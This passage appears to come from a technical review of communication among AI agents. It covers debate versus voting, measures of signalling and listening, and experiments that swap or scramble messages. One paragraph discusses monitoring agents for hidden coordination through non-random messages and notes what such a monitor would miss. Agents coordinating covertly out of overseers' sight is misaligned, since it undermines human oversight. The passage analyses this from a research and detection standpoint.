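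*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate among five agents with a vote on their first answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 models and compared nine debate answers with nine independent ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) had ten agents either debate or correct their own work over three rounds on GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems with unusually large numbers.

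| Study | Model | One answer | Debate | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% (best variant) | 76.9% (vote) |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% (best variant) | 72.4% (vote) |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Average of 23 | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% (vote) |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% (self-correction) |

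In the last row, debate more than doubles the score of a single answer, but agents that never see each other's work score slightly higher than debate. In the results of Choi and colleagues, most of the difference between the voting and debate averages for Qwen2.5-7B comes from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%.

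Whether two methods use equal computation also depends on what one counts. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, debaters and independent agents wrote about the same amount of text, but debaters also read each other's answers and so processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. With as many tokens as the debate used, the vote could have included roughly three times as many answers. Technical faults can also distort the comparison. Some debates had grown too long for the models' context windows unnoticed, and debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before Ferreira and colleagues corrected this.

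Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the small effect of debate. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of them give the right answer and two the wrong one. The new weights are then 6 and 4 on average, and the chance is still 60%. The chance of a correct answer may rise or fall in a single debate, but its expected value stays the same, a property that makes it a martingale.

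This argument assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one, which supporters of debate dispute. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. But Ferreira and colleagues found that agents corrected errors more often than they abandoned right answers. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stopped improving. The assumption therefore seems too pessimistic for the first exchange, although independent voting did at least as well with the same budget.

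Other comparisons at equal budgets had mixed results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that need several steps, except when it could not make good use of its context. But in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate beat voting by 1.3 points with comparable compute, and a system that combines the outputs of several models in layers beat voting by 2.7. Debate had a clearer advantage in *RedDebate* (2025), where it made responses safer than self-critique did, even when self-critique used as many output tokens. Debate probably helps on some tasks, but much of its advantage over a single answer comes from extra attempts.

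Messages can strongly influence agents even when they raise accuracy only slightly. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a condition in which three agents answered again for the same number of rounds without seeing any other answers. Depending on the model, debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. But the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher in debate than when they worked alone, because the messages often led agents to copy each other's mistakes.

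### Pooling private observations

In most of these debates, all the agents see the same question, so each can offer the others only reasoning they might have produced themselves. Eichhorn and colleagues studied a task in which agents collect different information. Each of five copies of a model had to predict the outputs of the same eight unknown mathematical functions and could test only eight inputs per function. By pooling their results, the copies could get up to 40 observations of each function instead of 8.

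Eichhorn and colleagues tested 13 models with ten matched sets of functions. In one condition, the agents worked alone. In the other, their instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not tell them to use it or mention that other agents existed. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and always predicting zero gives about 0.5.

| Model | Score alone | Messages per run | Gain with the board |
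|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.021 |

Four models never posted anything, and their scores still differed between the two conditions by −0.021 to +0.014. This range shows roughly how much scores vary for reasons other than messages. The gain for Claude Fable 5.1 lies within it, and only 4% of that model's agents read a message from another agent. Most of its agents solved the task alone and posted a summary at the end. The gains of the top three models are far too large to be explained by this variation.

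Extra computation is also an unlikely explanation, because agents had the same limits on responses and output tokens in both conditions, and reading and posting counted towards them. For Sol and Astra, Eichhorn and colleagues varied the number of tests and how many functions the agents shared. The gains were largest when all the functions were the same, and mostly disappeared when each agent could test 32 inputs per function on its own. Both results are consistent with agents benefiting from each other's observations. However, the comparison between shared and unshared functions is imperfect because it used the same scores for agents working alone.

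Argon's agents also planned their tests together. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold their queries until it had screened the inputs, and they then tested complementary inputs. Astra's agents, given the same functions, did not share results until they had used seven of their eight tests. This difference may explain why Argon gained so much more, but the evidence comes from a few transcripts. Eichhorn and colleagues recorded which messages the agents posted and read, but did not measure whether each message changed the receiver's solution.

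## Sending information and using it

The fact that an agent read another's message doesn't show that the message affected it. In *Jevolution*, Huang, Hooda and Gupta (2026) distinguish between producing a message, being exposed to it and being influenced by it. In their simulation, an AI model controls rabbits and wolves, and the rabbits can signal danger or food. A signal has a limited range and expires after six seconds, so a rabbit can send a warning that no other rabbit receives. Signalling also uses energy, so comparing runs with and without signals measures the combined effect of the information and the energy used to send it. In six pairs of runs, the difference in rabbit numbers was too uncertain to show whether signals helped or hurt.

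Lowe and colleagues made the definitions of positive signalling and positive listening exact. For signalling, the sequence of messages that an agent sends during an episode must depend statistically on the sequence of its observations or of its actions. For listening, at least one message m from another agent must change the agent's expected behaviour, compared with a message of all zeros:

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

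Here π is the receiver's policy, which gives the probability of each action, and o is what the receiver observes. The bars stand for a distance between the two expected courses of action.

Both definitions set a low bar, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, and most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree. The receiver described earlier, which relied on a message that was always 1, shows positive listening in the comparison with zeros because it chooses differently when it gets a 0. This case should not count, since the channel never carried any information. Comparing two messages that the sender actually uses avoids this problem.

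### Measures of sending

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) × p(m) ) ]

The probabilities come from counting how often action a follows message m over many episodes. The value is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action. But it can also be 0 for a sender that accurately reports what it has seen or done, because the formula includes only the next action. The formula also leaves out the receiver. Brandizzi makes this criticism too, and notes that several later papers still presented the measure as reliable.

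*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced speaker consistency in a different form. This version is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how predictable the action is from the symbol with how predictable the symbol is from the action. The two forms can give different results. An agent that always takes the same action and picks its symbols at random has a mutual information of 0, but it scores 0.5 on the 2018 version if the two parts are averaged, because its action is perfectly predictable.

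Context independence measures whether each concept has a symbol of its own. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, define it as

CI = (1/N) × Σ p(m_c | c) × p(c | m_c)

Here N is the number of concepts, and m_c is the symbol that most strongly indicates concept c. The score is 1 if the sender always uses the same symbol for a given concept and never uses that symbol for anything else. In the game, the sender tells the receiver how many blocks of which colour to collect. In one code that emerged, 7 stood for yellow, 2 for red and 6 for the number one, so "7, 6" meant one yellow block and "2, 6" meant one red block. This code scored 0.74. It was not fully regular, since the usual message was 8 for two blue blocks and 9 for three.

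Messages can carry information and still score low on context independence. Bogin and colleagues also tried a fixed code that assigned an arbitrary string of symbols to each task. Receivers completed almost all the tasks with this code, even with eight colours and three numbers, but its context independence was only 0.09 to 0.17. Synonyms also lower the score. If a sender alternates between two symbols for each concept and uses them for nothing else, a receiver can always identify the concept, yet the score is 0.5. The score also varies with the number of symbols and concepts, so codes can be compared fairly only if they have the same number of each.

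Message entropy measures how variable the sender's messages are for a given observation o:

H(M | o) = −Σ p(m | o) × log p(m | o)

Low message entropy for an observation means that the sender nearly always sends the same message for it. However, a sender that uses one message for everything also has low entropy, namely 0. Lowe and colleagues therefore conclude that message entropy measures neither signalling nor listening. It becomes informative when one subtracts its average across observations from the entropy of the messages over all observations. The difference is the mutual information between messages and observations, which is 0 for the sender with only one message because both entropies are 0.

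### Measures of use

Instantaneous coordination, also from Jaques and colleagues, uses the speaker consistency formula but defines a as the receiver's next action. It therefore accounts for the receiver's behavior, but it can fail badly if the right action depends on the combination of message and context.

Suppose a receiver walks along a corridor that runs from west to east, looking for a treasure on the north or south side. The sender can see the treasure and sends "north" or "south". The receiver may enter at either end, and it knows which. To go north, it must turn left if it came in from the west and right if it came in from the east. The four combinations are equally likely:

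| Entrance | Message | Turn | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | north | left | 1/4 |
| West | south | right | 1/4 |
| East | north | right | 1/4 |
| East | south | left | 1/4 |

Over all rounds, the receiver turns left after half of the "north" messages and turns right after the other half. Each pairing of message and turn has a frequency of 1/4, as it would if they were unrelated, so the mutual information is 0 bits. In the rounds that begin at the west entrance, however, "north" always leads to a left turn and "south" to a right turn, so the mutual information is 1 bit, as it was for the two-symbol sender that never erred. It is also 1 bit in the rounds that begin at the east entrance.

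The receiver follows every message correctly, yet its instantaneous coordination is 0. This would rise to 0.53 bits if the receiver entered from the west nine times in ten, with the same rule for using messages. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example in which one agent truthfully announces its next action and the other picks the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, each reply is best equally often, and averaging over the payoffs again hides the effect of the announcement.

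Instantaneous coordination can also be high when the receiver ignores the message. Suppose sender and receiver can both see the weather. The sender says "rain" when it rains, and the receiver takes an umbrella because it has seen the rain, so the message and the action always go together. Lowe and colleagues list a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is sufficient only if the message and the action don't both depend on something both agents know. In their own games, both agents could see all the payoffs, which could affect both the message and the action.

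The causal influence of communication avoids both errors by changing the message while keeping everything else the same. In each round, the researcher gives the receiver every possible message in turn and records the probability of each action. If x is everything the receiver knows apart from the message, the influence in that round is

CIC = Σ p(m) × p(a | x, m) × log [ p(a | x, m) / p(a | x) ]

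The sum runs over all messages and actions, and p(a | x) is the receiver's average behaviour over the messages. The researcher then averages the result over rounds. This average is 1 bit in the corridor example and 0 in the umbrella example. Huang and colleagues describe a similar experiment with animals, in which biologists played back different vervet alarm calls with no predator present and the vervets gave different defensive responses.

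In the procedure that Lowe and colleagues describe, p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m in that round. A sender that reliably reports the treasure's position sends one message with certainty, so the message does not vary and the result is 0, even if the receiver would obey any message. A better choice for p(m) is how often the receiver gets m over many rounds with the same x. The basic measure also covers only the receiver's next action. For longer games, Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a sample of messages and following the receiver's behaviour for several steps.

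Even a perfect measurement of influence doesn't show that the message was informative. The following pairs all play the corridor game, with causal influence calculated from how often each message occurs:

| Sender | Receiver | Information about the treasure | Causal influence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the side | Follows the message | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Reports the side | Always turns left | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
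| Tosses a coin | Follows the message | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Reports the side | Does the opposite | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |

Lazaridou and Baroni treat high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening, and therefore for communication. The coin-tossing sender is a counterexample to the step from positive listening to communication, because its receiver responds fully to messages that carry no information about the treasure. The last pair is the extreme case from Shea and colleagues, and it scores as high as the perfect pair on both measures.

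### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues tested whether trained agents can signal without listening. They used matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives both payoffs for every combination. The agents' interests overlapped only in part. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol. One agent, chosen at random, sent first, and the other saw its symbol before replying. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 actions to choose from, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively.

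When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, speaker consistency was 0.000. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made it harder to predict what the other agent would do. With these changing payoffs, every measure of sending suggested communication. In games with two actions, speaker consistency was about 0.2 nats, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Context independence was 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random messages, and message entropy was 1.12 nats, compared with 1.39. In plots of the agents' choices, one agent's messages seemed to indicate its next action.

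They then trained new agents with scrambled messages. Whatever symbol an agent sent, both agents saw a random one in its place. Speaker consistency still compared each agent's action with the symbol it had originally sent. The table gives the results in nats, along with those of two further conditions:

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
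| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages barely changed speaker consistency. The other agent never saw the original symbols, so they cannot have become informative because they helped it. Rewards hardly changed either. In 2×2 games, the average was 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

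Speaker consistency remained high when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained because an agent's action and message came from separate output layers that shared the same earlier layers. To choose good actions, those shared layers must learn to represent the payoffs in a way that separates rounds calling for different actions. The message output uses the same representation, so its symbols tend to differ between these rounds too, even if its own weights are random. With separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028 in 2×2 games. In 4×4 games, about a quarter of the normal value remained, so Lowe and colleagues' description of the effect as having completely disappeared is a little too strong.

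Direct tests of the receivers confirmed that the messages had little influence, but the published figures are not on the usual scale. Mutual information is 0 if changing the message has no effect on the action. The lowest possible value in the paper's results is instead the natural logarithm of the number of symbols: ln 4, ln 6 or ln 10. The formula that Lowe and colleagues print would give 0, so the calculation behind the results presumably differed from it. Giving each of M symbols a probability of 1/M and dividing by that probability once too often would add exactly ln M. If this is what happened, subtracting the floor recovers the ordinary mutual information:

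| Game | Floor | Reported average | Difference in nats | Games within 2% of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | ln 4 = 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | ln 6 = 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | ln 10 = 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

With two actions, a message's influence could be at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The measured influence was about 3% of that. A reader who mistook 1.408 for ordinary mutual information would conclude that the influence was large.

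Although the symbols help to predict what an opponent will do, they apparently added little to what the payoffs already revealed, which may explain why the agents ignored them. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict the opponent's action from the receiver's inputs, and leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce the networks' accuracy.

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this failure could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, a common design in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that it is frequent. They found the same pattern when agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds. In 2×2 games of this kind, speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks. But these were small games with single symbols, and the measures covered only the next action. They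 conclude more generally that researchers should intervene on messages instead of relying on correlations.

Inspecting the receiver's weights cannot replace intervening. If all the weights on incoming messages are zero, the messages cannot affect the receiver. But in these games, the weights on messages were about as large as those on the payoffs, even though the messages had almost no effect.

### Rewarding influence

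If agents tend to ignore messages, one remedy is to reward senders for having an effect. Jaques and colleagues gave an agent an extra reward for each message, equal to

c = Σ p(a | m, x) × log [ p(a | m, x) / p(a | x) ]

summed over the receiver's possible actions, and then over all receivers. Suppose a receiver would turn left half of the time on average over the messages it might have got, but turns left for certain after "north". The sender then earns ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaged over messages, this reward is the causal influence of communication, a measure that Lowe and colleagues developed at the same time.

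Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and they can't harvest while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. For most of training, agents with both a channel and the influence reward earned more in total than agents with only the channel. Agents with both finished with totals of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. In Cleanup, results were best when the part of the network that chose messages was rewarded only for influence.

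A message can influence a receiver without being useful or truthful, as the coin-tossing sender shows. Jaques and colleagues reply that receivers can ignore messages. The part of each network that chooses actions learns only from the reward in the game, so it should respond to a message only if doing so brings in more apples. In support, they report that across 100 training conditions with different settings and random starting points, agents whose actions were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is only weak evidence that the messages caused the higher earnings, because some settings may have produced agents that were better at everything, including using messages.

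The reply also depends on receivers having learned well which messages to trust. The language models that Cheng and colleagues tested often followed mismatched messages to a wrong answer, so a message can influence a receiver and make it do worse. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence over time, but that this might not hold if agents met only once. They also accept that an agent may influence others through its actions in ways that do not help them.

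In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when they restricted the analysis to steps with at least average influence. They interpret this as selective listening, which is plausible, since most messages may have been irrelevant to what the receiver was doing. But the comparison is partly circular, because influence measures how strongly the receiver's action depends on the message. Choosing steps with high influence therefore tends to select steps where the message and the action are related.

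Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) reported a much less favourable result in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiment, a sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a receiver, which saw a different digit and had to give the sum of the two. Without communication, the receiver could be right only one time in ten. The researchers trained 50 pairs under each of five conditions and counted a run as good if the average reward was above 0.2.

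| Additional training goal | Good runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Sender earns a reward for influence | 0 |
| Receiver should respond to messages | 44 |
| Sender's messages should depend on what it sees | 49 |
| Both of the last two | 50 |

Rewarding the sender for influence did not help. Eccles and colleagues explain that, for a given receiver, the most influential messages don't depend on the digit the sender sees. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the sender to use different symbols for different digits, and the receiver has nothing to learn from. The two goals that worked directly target positive signalling and positive listening. But Eccles and colleagues point out that most policies that maximise these goals don't earn a high reward, since a sender could report irrelevant facts and a receiver could respond to them in unhelpful ways. They see the goals as a way to get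 agents to start using the channel, after which the task reward can shape a useful code.

Eccles and colleagues also tested a longer game in which the sender can find a treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but only the receiver can reach it. The influence reward again brought no significant improvement, while the two other goals together raised the share of successful runs from 28% to 94%. In a typical successful run, when the sender used one particular symbol, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. To check that the receiver responded to this symbol as expected, they took over the channel after 100 time steps and sent it continuously. The receiver reached the tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the channel alone. This is stronger evidence than a high influence score because the receiver's behaviour changed in the way the sender's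 use of the symbol predicted.

### The same distinction with language models

Buscemi and colleagues tested for both signalling and listening in their games with numerical messages. When told to communicate, copies of GPT-4o and three other language models all mostly sent numbers from a small set, often ones that appeared in the payoffs. The receivers' choices depended on which numbers the other agent sent. When the receivers instead got random numbers from outside, presented in the same way, their choices did not depend on the numbers in single-round games, and depended on them no more than expected by chance over repeated rounds. Receiving random numbers could still change how often agents cooperated, as in ten-round Snowdrift, but which numbers they received apparently did not matter.

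The four models' messages had a similar structure, but the effects on cooperation differed between models. Buscemi and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone monitoring agents for hidden coordination look mainly for non-random messages. This is a sensible early warning, since a monitor may not know how a particular model normally behaves. But it would detect only whether agents send signals, not whether other agents use them, and the agents that Lowe and colleagues trained with scrambled messages would also have triggered it. Confirming coordination would still require changing the messages and observing what the receiver does. Zhang and Emu make the same distinction for latent messages, where decoding a fact shows only that the message contains it.

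For language models that hold different pieces of evidence, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) divides the sending side further, into sufficiency and selection, and separates both from utilisation. Sufficiency is whether the message format can preserve the information needed. If agents may send only a yes-or-no vote, for example, the receiver cannot tell strong evidence from weak. Selection is whether the sender identifies the relevant evidence and includes it, and utilisation is whether the receiver draws the right conclusion from what it gets. The paper tests these on tasks for which probability theory gives the exact best prediction, and also checks the messages themselves. A wrong answer can then be traced to a format that is too narrow, a fact the sender left out or a mistake by the receiver, which all need different remedies.

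## Replacing the message with the wrong one

When one vervet monkey gives a leopard alarm and the others run into the trees, they may be reacting to the call or to the leopard itself. The playback experiment mentioned earlier, which Robert Seyfarth and colleagues reported in 1980, separated these explanations. According to *The Indexical Voice*, the monkeys ran into trees when they heard recordings of leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms. There was no predator to see, so the recordings must have caused the difference in behaviour.

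Researchers had to compare the calls with each other, because comparing a leopard alarm with silence might have shown only that monkeys react to a sudden noise. *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling* describes a later experiment that allows both comparisons. Researchers showed wild vervets an unfamiliar soft toy and played an alarm call from a member of the group, a different kind of call, or nothing.

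Playback experiments show how receivers respond to a call, but not how reliably the call indicates a predator. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) confirmed that the calls for leopards, eagles and snakes sound clearly different, but noted that vervets make similar sounds in aggressive encounters. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* adds that many calls that seemed specific to one predator occur in several situations. Researchers therefore also have to record when the senders call.

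### Changing only the message

The experiment is easier with AI models because a researcher can run the same receiver twice from exactly the same state. The researcher first runs the sender on every example and saves its messages. The receiver then gets each example with its matching message, and the researcher records the answer. Next, the receiver gets the same example with a different message, while its prompt, weights and text-generation settings stay the same. If the receiver picks its words partly at random, the researcher also reuses the random seed or averages over several runs. The difference between the two scores over all examples is the effect of changing the message.

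Zhang and Emu recommend checking that the software does this. If the researcher prevents the receiver from reading the message, matched and mismatched messages must give the same results. Replacing a message with an exact copy of itself must also leave the results unchanged. No other information may pass from sender to receiver, since a prompt that quoted the sender's answer would undo the replacement.

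Each replacement keeps some properties of the original message and removes others:

| Replacement | What it keeps | Likely reason if the matched message does better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The receiver benefits from having a message, for whatever reason |
| Zeros | Length | The same, or the zeros disrupt the receiver |
| Random numbers with the same mean and variance | Length and typical size of the numbers | The receiver needs the structure of a real message |
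| Mismatched message | Everything that real messages have in common | The receiver uses content specific to the example |
| Message the receiver generates itself | The example and the amount of computation | The sender contributes something of its own |
| Message with one fact changed | Everything except that fact | The receiver uses that fact |

For the random replacement, the researcher draws new numbers with the same mean and variance as the real message, so the receiver gets numbers of a familiar size. These numbers still lack the patterns of a real message, and a receiver may fail for that reason alone. When Cheng and colleagues used such numbers on standard benchmarks, accuracy collapsed. A mismatched message has these patterns because the sender produced it in the usual way. Researchers often shuffle the messages so that none stays with its own example, which changes the pairing but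 keeps the set of messages the same.

The choice of the other example affects what the comparison measures. If both examples are geometry problems, a message that prompts the receiver to draw a diagram may help with either, and the comparison will not count this as useful content. Zhang and Emu used messages of similar length from the same test, and suggest adding messages from another test to measure what the examples have in common. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched messages even more closely. It replaced a growing share of each latent message with states from an example of similar length on the same subject or type of task, rescaled to the original size. The receivers saw only a fixed instruction and the message, not the task itself.

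As the replaced share rose from 0 to 100%, the accuracy of Qwen receivers on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 22.7% to 0.4%. Their accuracy at giving the next action in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, fell from 30.4% to 7.5%. Some of these answers may have stayed correct because tasks of the same type sometimes call for the same next action.

Text messages allow more specific changes. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) set up comparisons between the full message and four replacements: an unrelated message, a message supporting the opposite answer, the facts and reasoning without the suggested answer, and the suggested answer alone. If the answer alone has as much effect as the full message, the receiver may simply be copying the answer.

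Meng and colleagues also replaced some of the numbers inside the receiver. They gave it either a message with shuffled tokens or no message, but restored numbers it had computed after reading the original message. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require combining facts, this reproduced more than 96% of the changes in answers that the original message had caused. Using the internal changes caused by a different message still reproduced 41% of the changed answers in one model and 55% in another, so many of these changes did not require the right message.

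### Splitting the gain in two

With three scores, a researcher can divide the gain from a channel into two parts:

matched − none = (mismatched − none) + (matched − mismatched)

The mismatched score cancels out, so this is always true. The first part is the effect of getting a typical message that belongs to another example. The second is the effect of getting the right message instead of the wrong one.

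Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS, the system in which copies of one model pass each other internal states. They used two sizes of Qwen3 and three tests: GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, ARC-Challenge, and MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Each time the receiver answered a question with the matched message, they also ran it with four mismatched ones and averaged the results. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

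| Test | Model | Questions | Repetitions | Matched − none | Mismatched − none | Matched − mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

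On GSM8K, the smaller model was about as accurate with the channel as without it, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled. A mismatched message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 of them. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero, so the receiver was sensitive to the content. For the larger model, both estimates have the opposite sign, but they come from only 60 questions.

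On MATH-500, more than half of the smaller model's 15-point gain remained when the messages were about other problems. One possible reason is that Zhang and Emu stopped the receiver after 2,048 tokens and scored a missing answer as wrong. If messages made the receiver answer sooner whatever their content, fewer answers would be missing and accuracy would rise.

The remaining 6.67 points have a 95% interval from 0.42 to 12.50. With four mismatched runs for each of 60 questions, 0.42 points is one run out of 240, so the evidence for an effect of content is weak. Testing six combinations weakens it further, because if content had no effect in any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

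### Five measures

The comparison of matched and mismatched messages gives one of the five measures that Zhang and Emu define. They call it content-attributable gain. They measure positive signalling with the decoder described earlier. The other three are also comparisons between conditions:

| Measure | Quantity | Conditions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Positive listening | Receiver's predictions | Matched and no message |
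| Causal influence of communication | Receiver's predictions | Matched and mismatched |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy | Matched and mismatched |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy | Matched and self-generated |

For predictions, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two messages the receiver gets. The divergence is then the mutual information between the coin and the receiver's next token. It is 0 if the two messages lead to the same next-token probabilities, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the token always reveals which message the receiver got.

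Zhang and Emu's version of positive listening shares a weakness with Lowe and colleagues' definition, because a receiver may react to the absence of a message. In the 8B model, the first token of the response depended much less on which message the receiver got than on whether it got one. But these first-token divergences did not predict changes in accuracy. On MATH-500, messages raised accuracy even in runs where the first token barely changed. This is not very surprising for a model that reasons at length before answering, because its first token may be a poor indicator of its conclusion.

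### Whether the sender was needed

Content about the right example may help even if the receiver could have produced it alone. To test this, Zhang and Emu had the receiver generate a message for itself through the same channel, with the same amount of computation. This splits the effect of content again:

matched − mismatched = (self-generated − mismatched) + (matched − self-generated)

On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's messages than with messages it generated itself, although the interval for this difference includes zero. The 5.17-point effect of content is therefore no evidence that a separate sender helped. On MATH-500, the smaller model scored 6.67 points higher with the sender's messages, but this interval also includes zero.

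On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's messages than with messages it wrote itself, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. The sender's messages also added 10.00 points compared with no message, so the messages the model wrote itself added nothing. Messages about other problems added 8.13 points, and it is hard to see why a message about the problem at hand should help less than one about a different problem. In a single run of 40 questions, 10 points is a net difference of four answers, so chance may explain much of this. The agents are also copies of one model, so the sender could contribute only what its instructions or its place in the sequence led it to produce.

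*LatBridge* gives a clearer example of a message that helps the receiver without any contribution from the sender. In the system's basic mode, an intermediate model reads the sender's hidden states and generates the message for the receiver. In its accelerated mode, the system builds the message directly from the words of the task and leaves out the sender's states. With the larger models, average accuracy on MATH was 28.7% in the basic mode and 50.5% in the accelerated mode. Changing the sender did not affect the accelerated scores. One combination of intermediate model and receiver, for instance, scored 57.0% with either sender. A mismatched message would presumably lower such scores sharply, because the receiver can learn about the problem only from the message. That drop would show that the message describes the problem, but not that the sender helped to solve it.

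### Counting corrected answers

In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that a message can turn wrong answers right on individual questions without carrying useful content. They tested pairs of Qwen models that exchanged either text or KV caches through *Cache-to-Cache*. For each question, they considered an ideal selector that picks a correct answer whenever the receiver gives one, with or without a message. This selector gains even from useless messages, because any change in the input alters some answers and the selector keeps only the improvements.

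To measure this effect, Li and colleagues gave the receiver messages written for other questions, or the same question with its options in a different order. They resampled the results so that these inputs changed as many answers as the real messages did. Across seven combinations of model pair and test, the selector's median gain over the receiver alone with these inputs was 76% of its gain with real messages.

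For the largest pair on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, these inputs reproduced 55% of the selector's gain from text messages, so text fixed more answers than a disturbance alone would. They reproduced 131% of the gain from KV caches, which gives no sign that the caches carried useful content. Ordinary accuracy followed the same pattern, with the receiver answering 617 of 742 questions correctly alone, 645 with text and 598 with caches. Unlike the selector's gain, these scores also count the correct answers that a message made wrong.

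### When a wrong message is worse than none

A large difference between matched and mismatched messages can also exaggerate the benefit of communicating. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. A diffusion language model starts with text in which some words are masked, then fills in and revises these words over several passes. In their system, the sender compresses its internal state during this process into four lists of 128 numbers, which the receiver uses in its own passes. Gazzaev and colleagues trained only the channel, not the models.

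The agents work on three tasks. In the synthetic task, each agent holds some of the facts in a chain of two to four lookups, and the receiver must give the final result. In the code task, the receiver is told which of ten codes to find, and the other agent has the table of codes. In the third task, both agents get the same question from QASC, a set of science questions with eight answer options each. Each question normally requires combining two facts, and each agent gets one of them.

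| Task | No message | Mismatched | Matched | Matched − none | Mismatched − none | Matched − mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8.6% | 9.3% | 72.9% | +64.3 | +0.7 | +63.6 |
| Codes | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | +90.2 | −9.8 | +100.0 |
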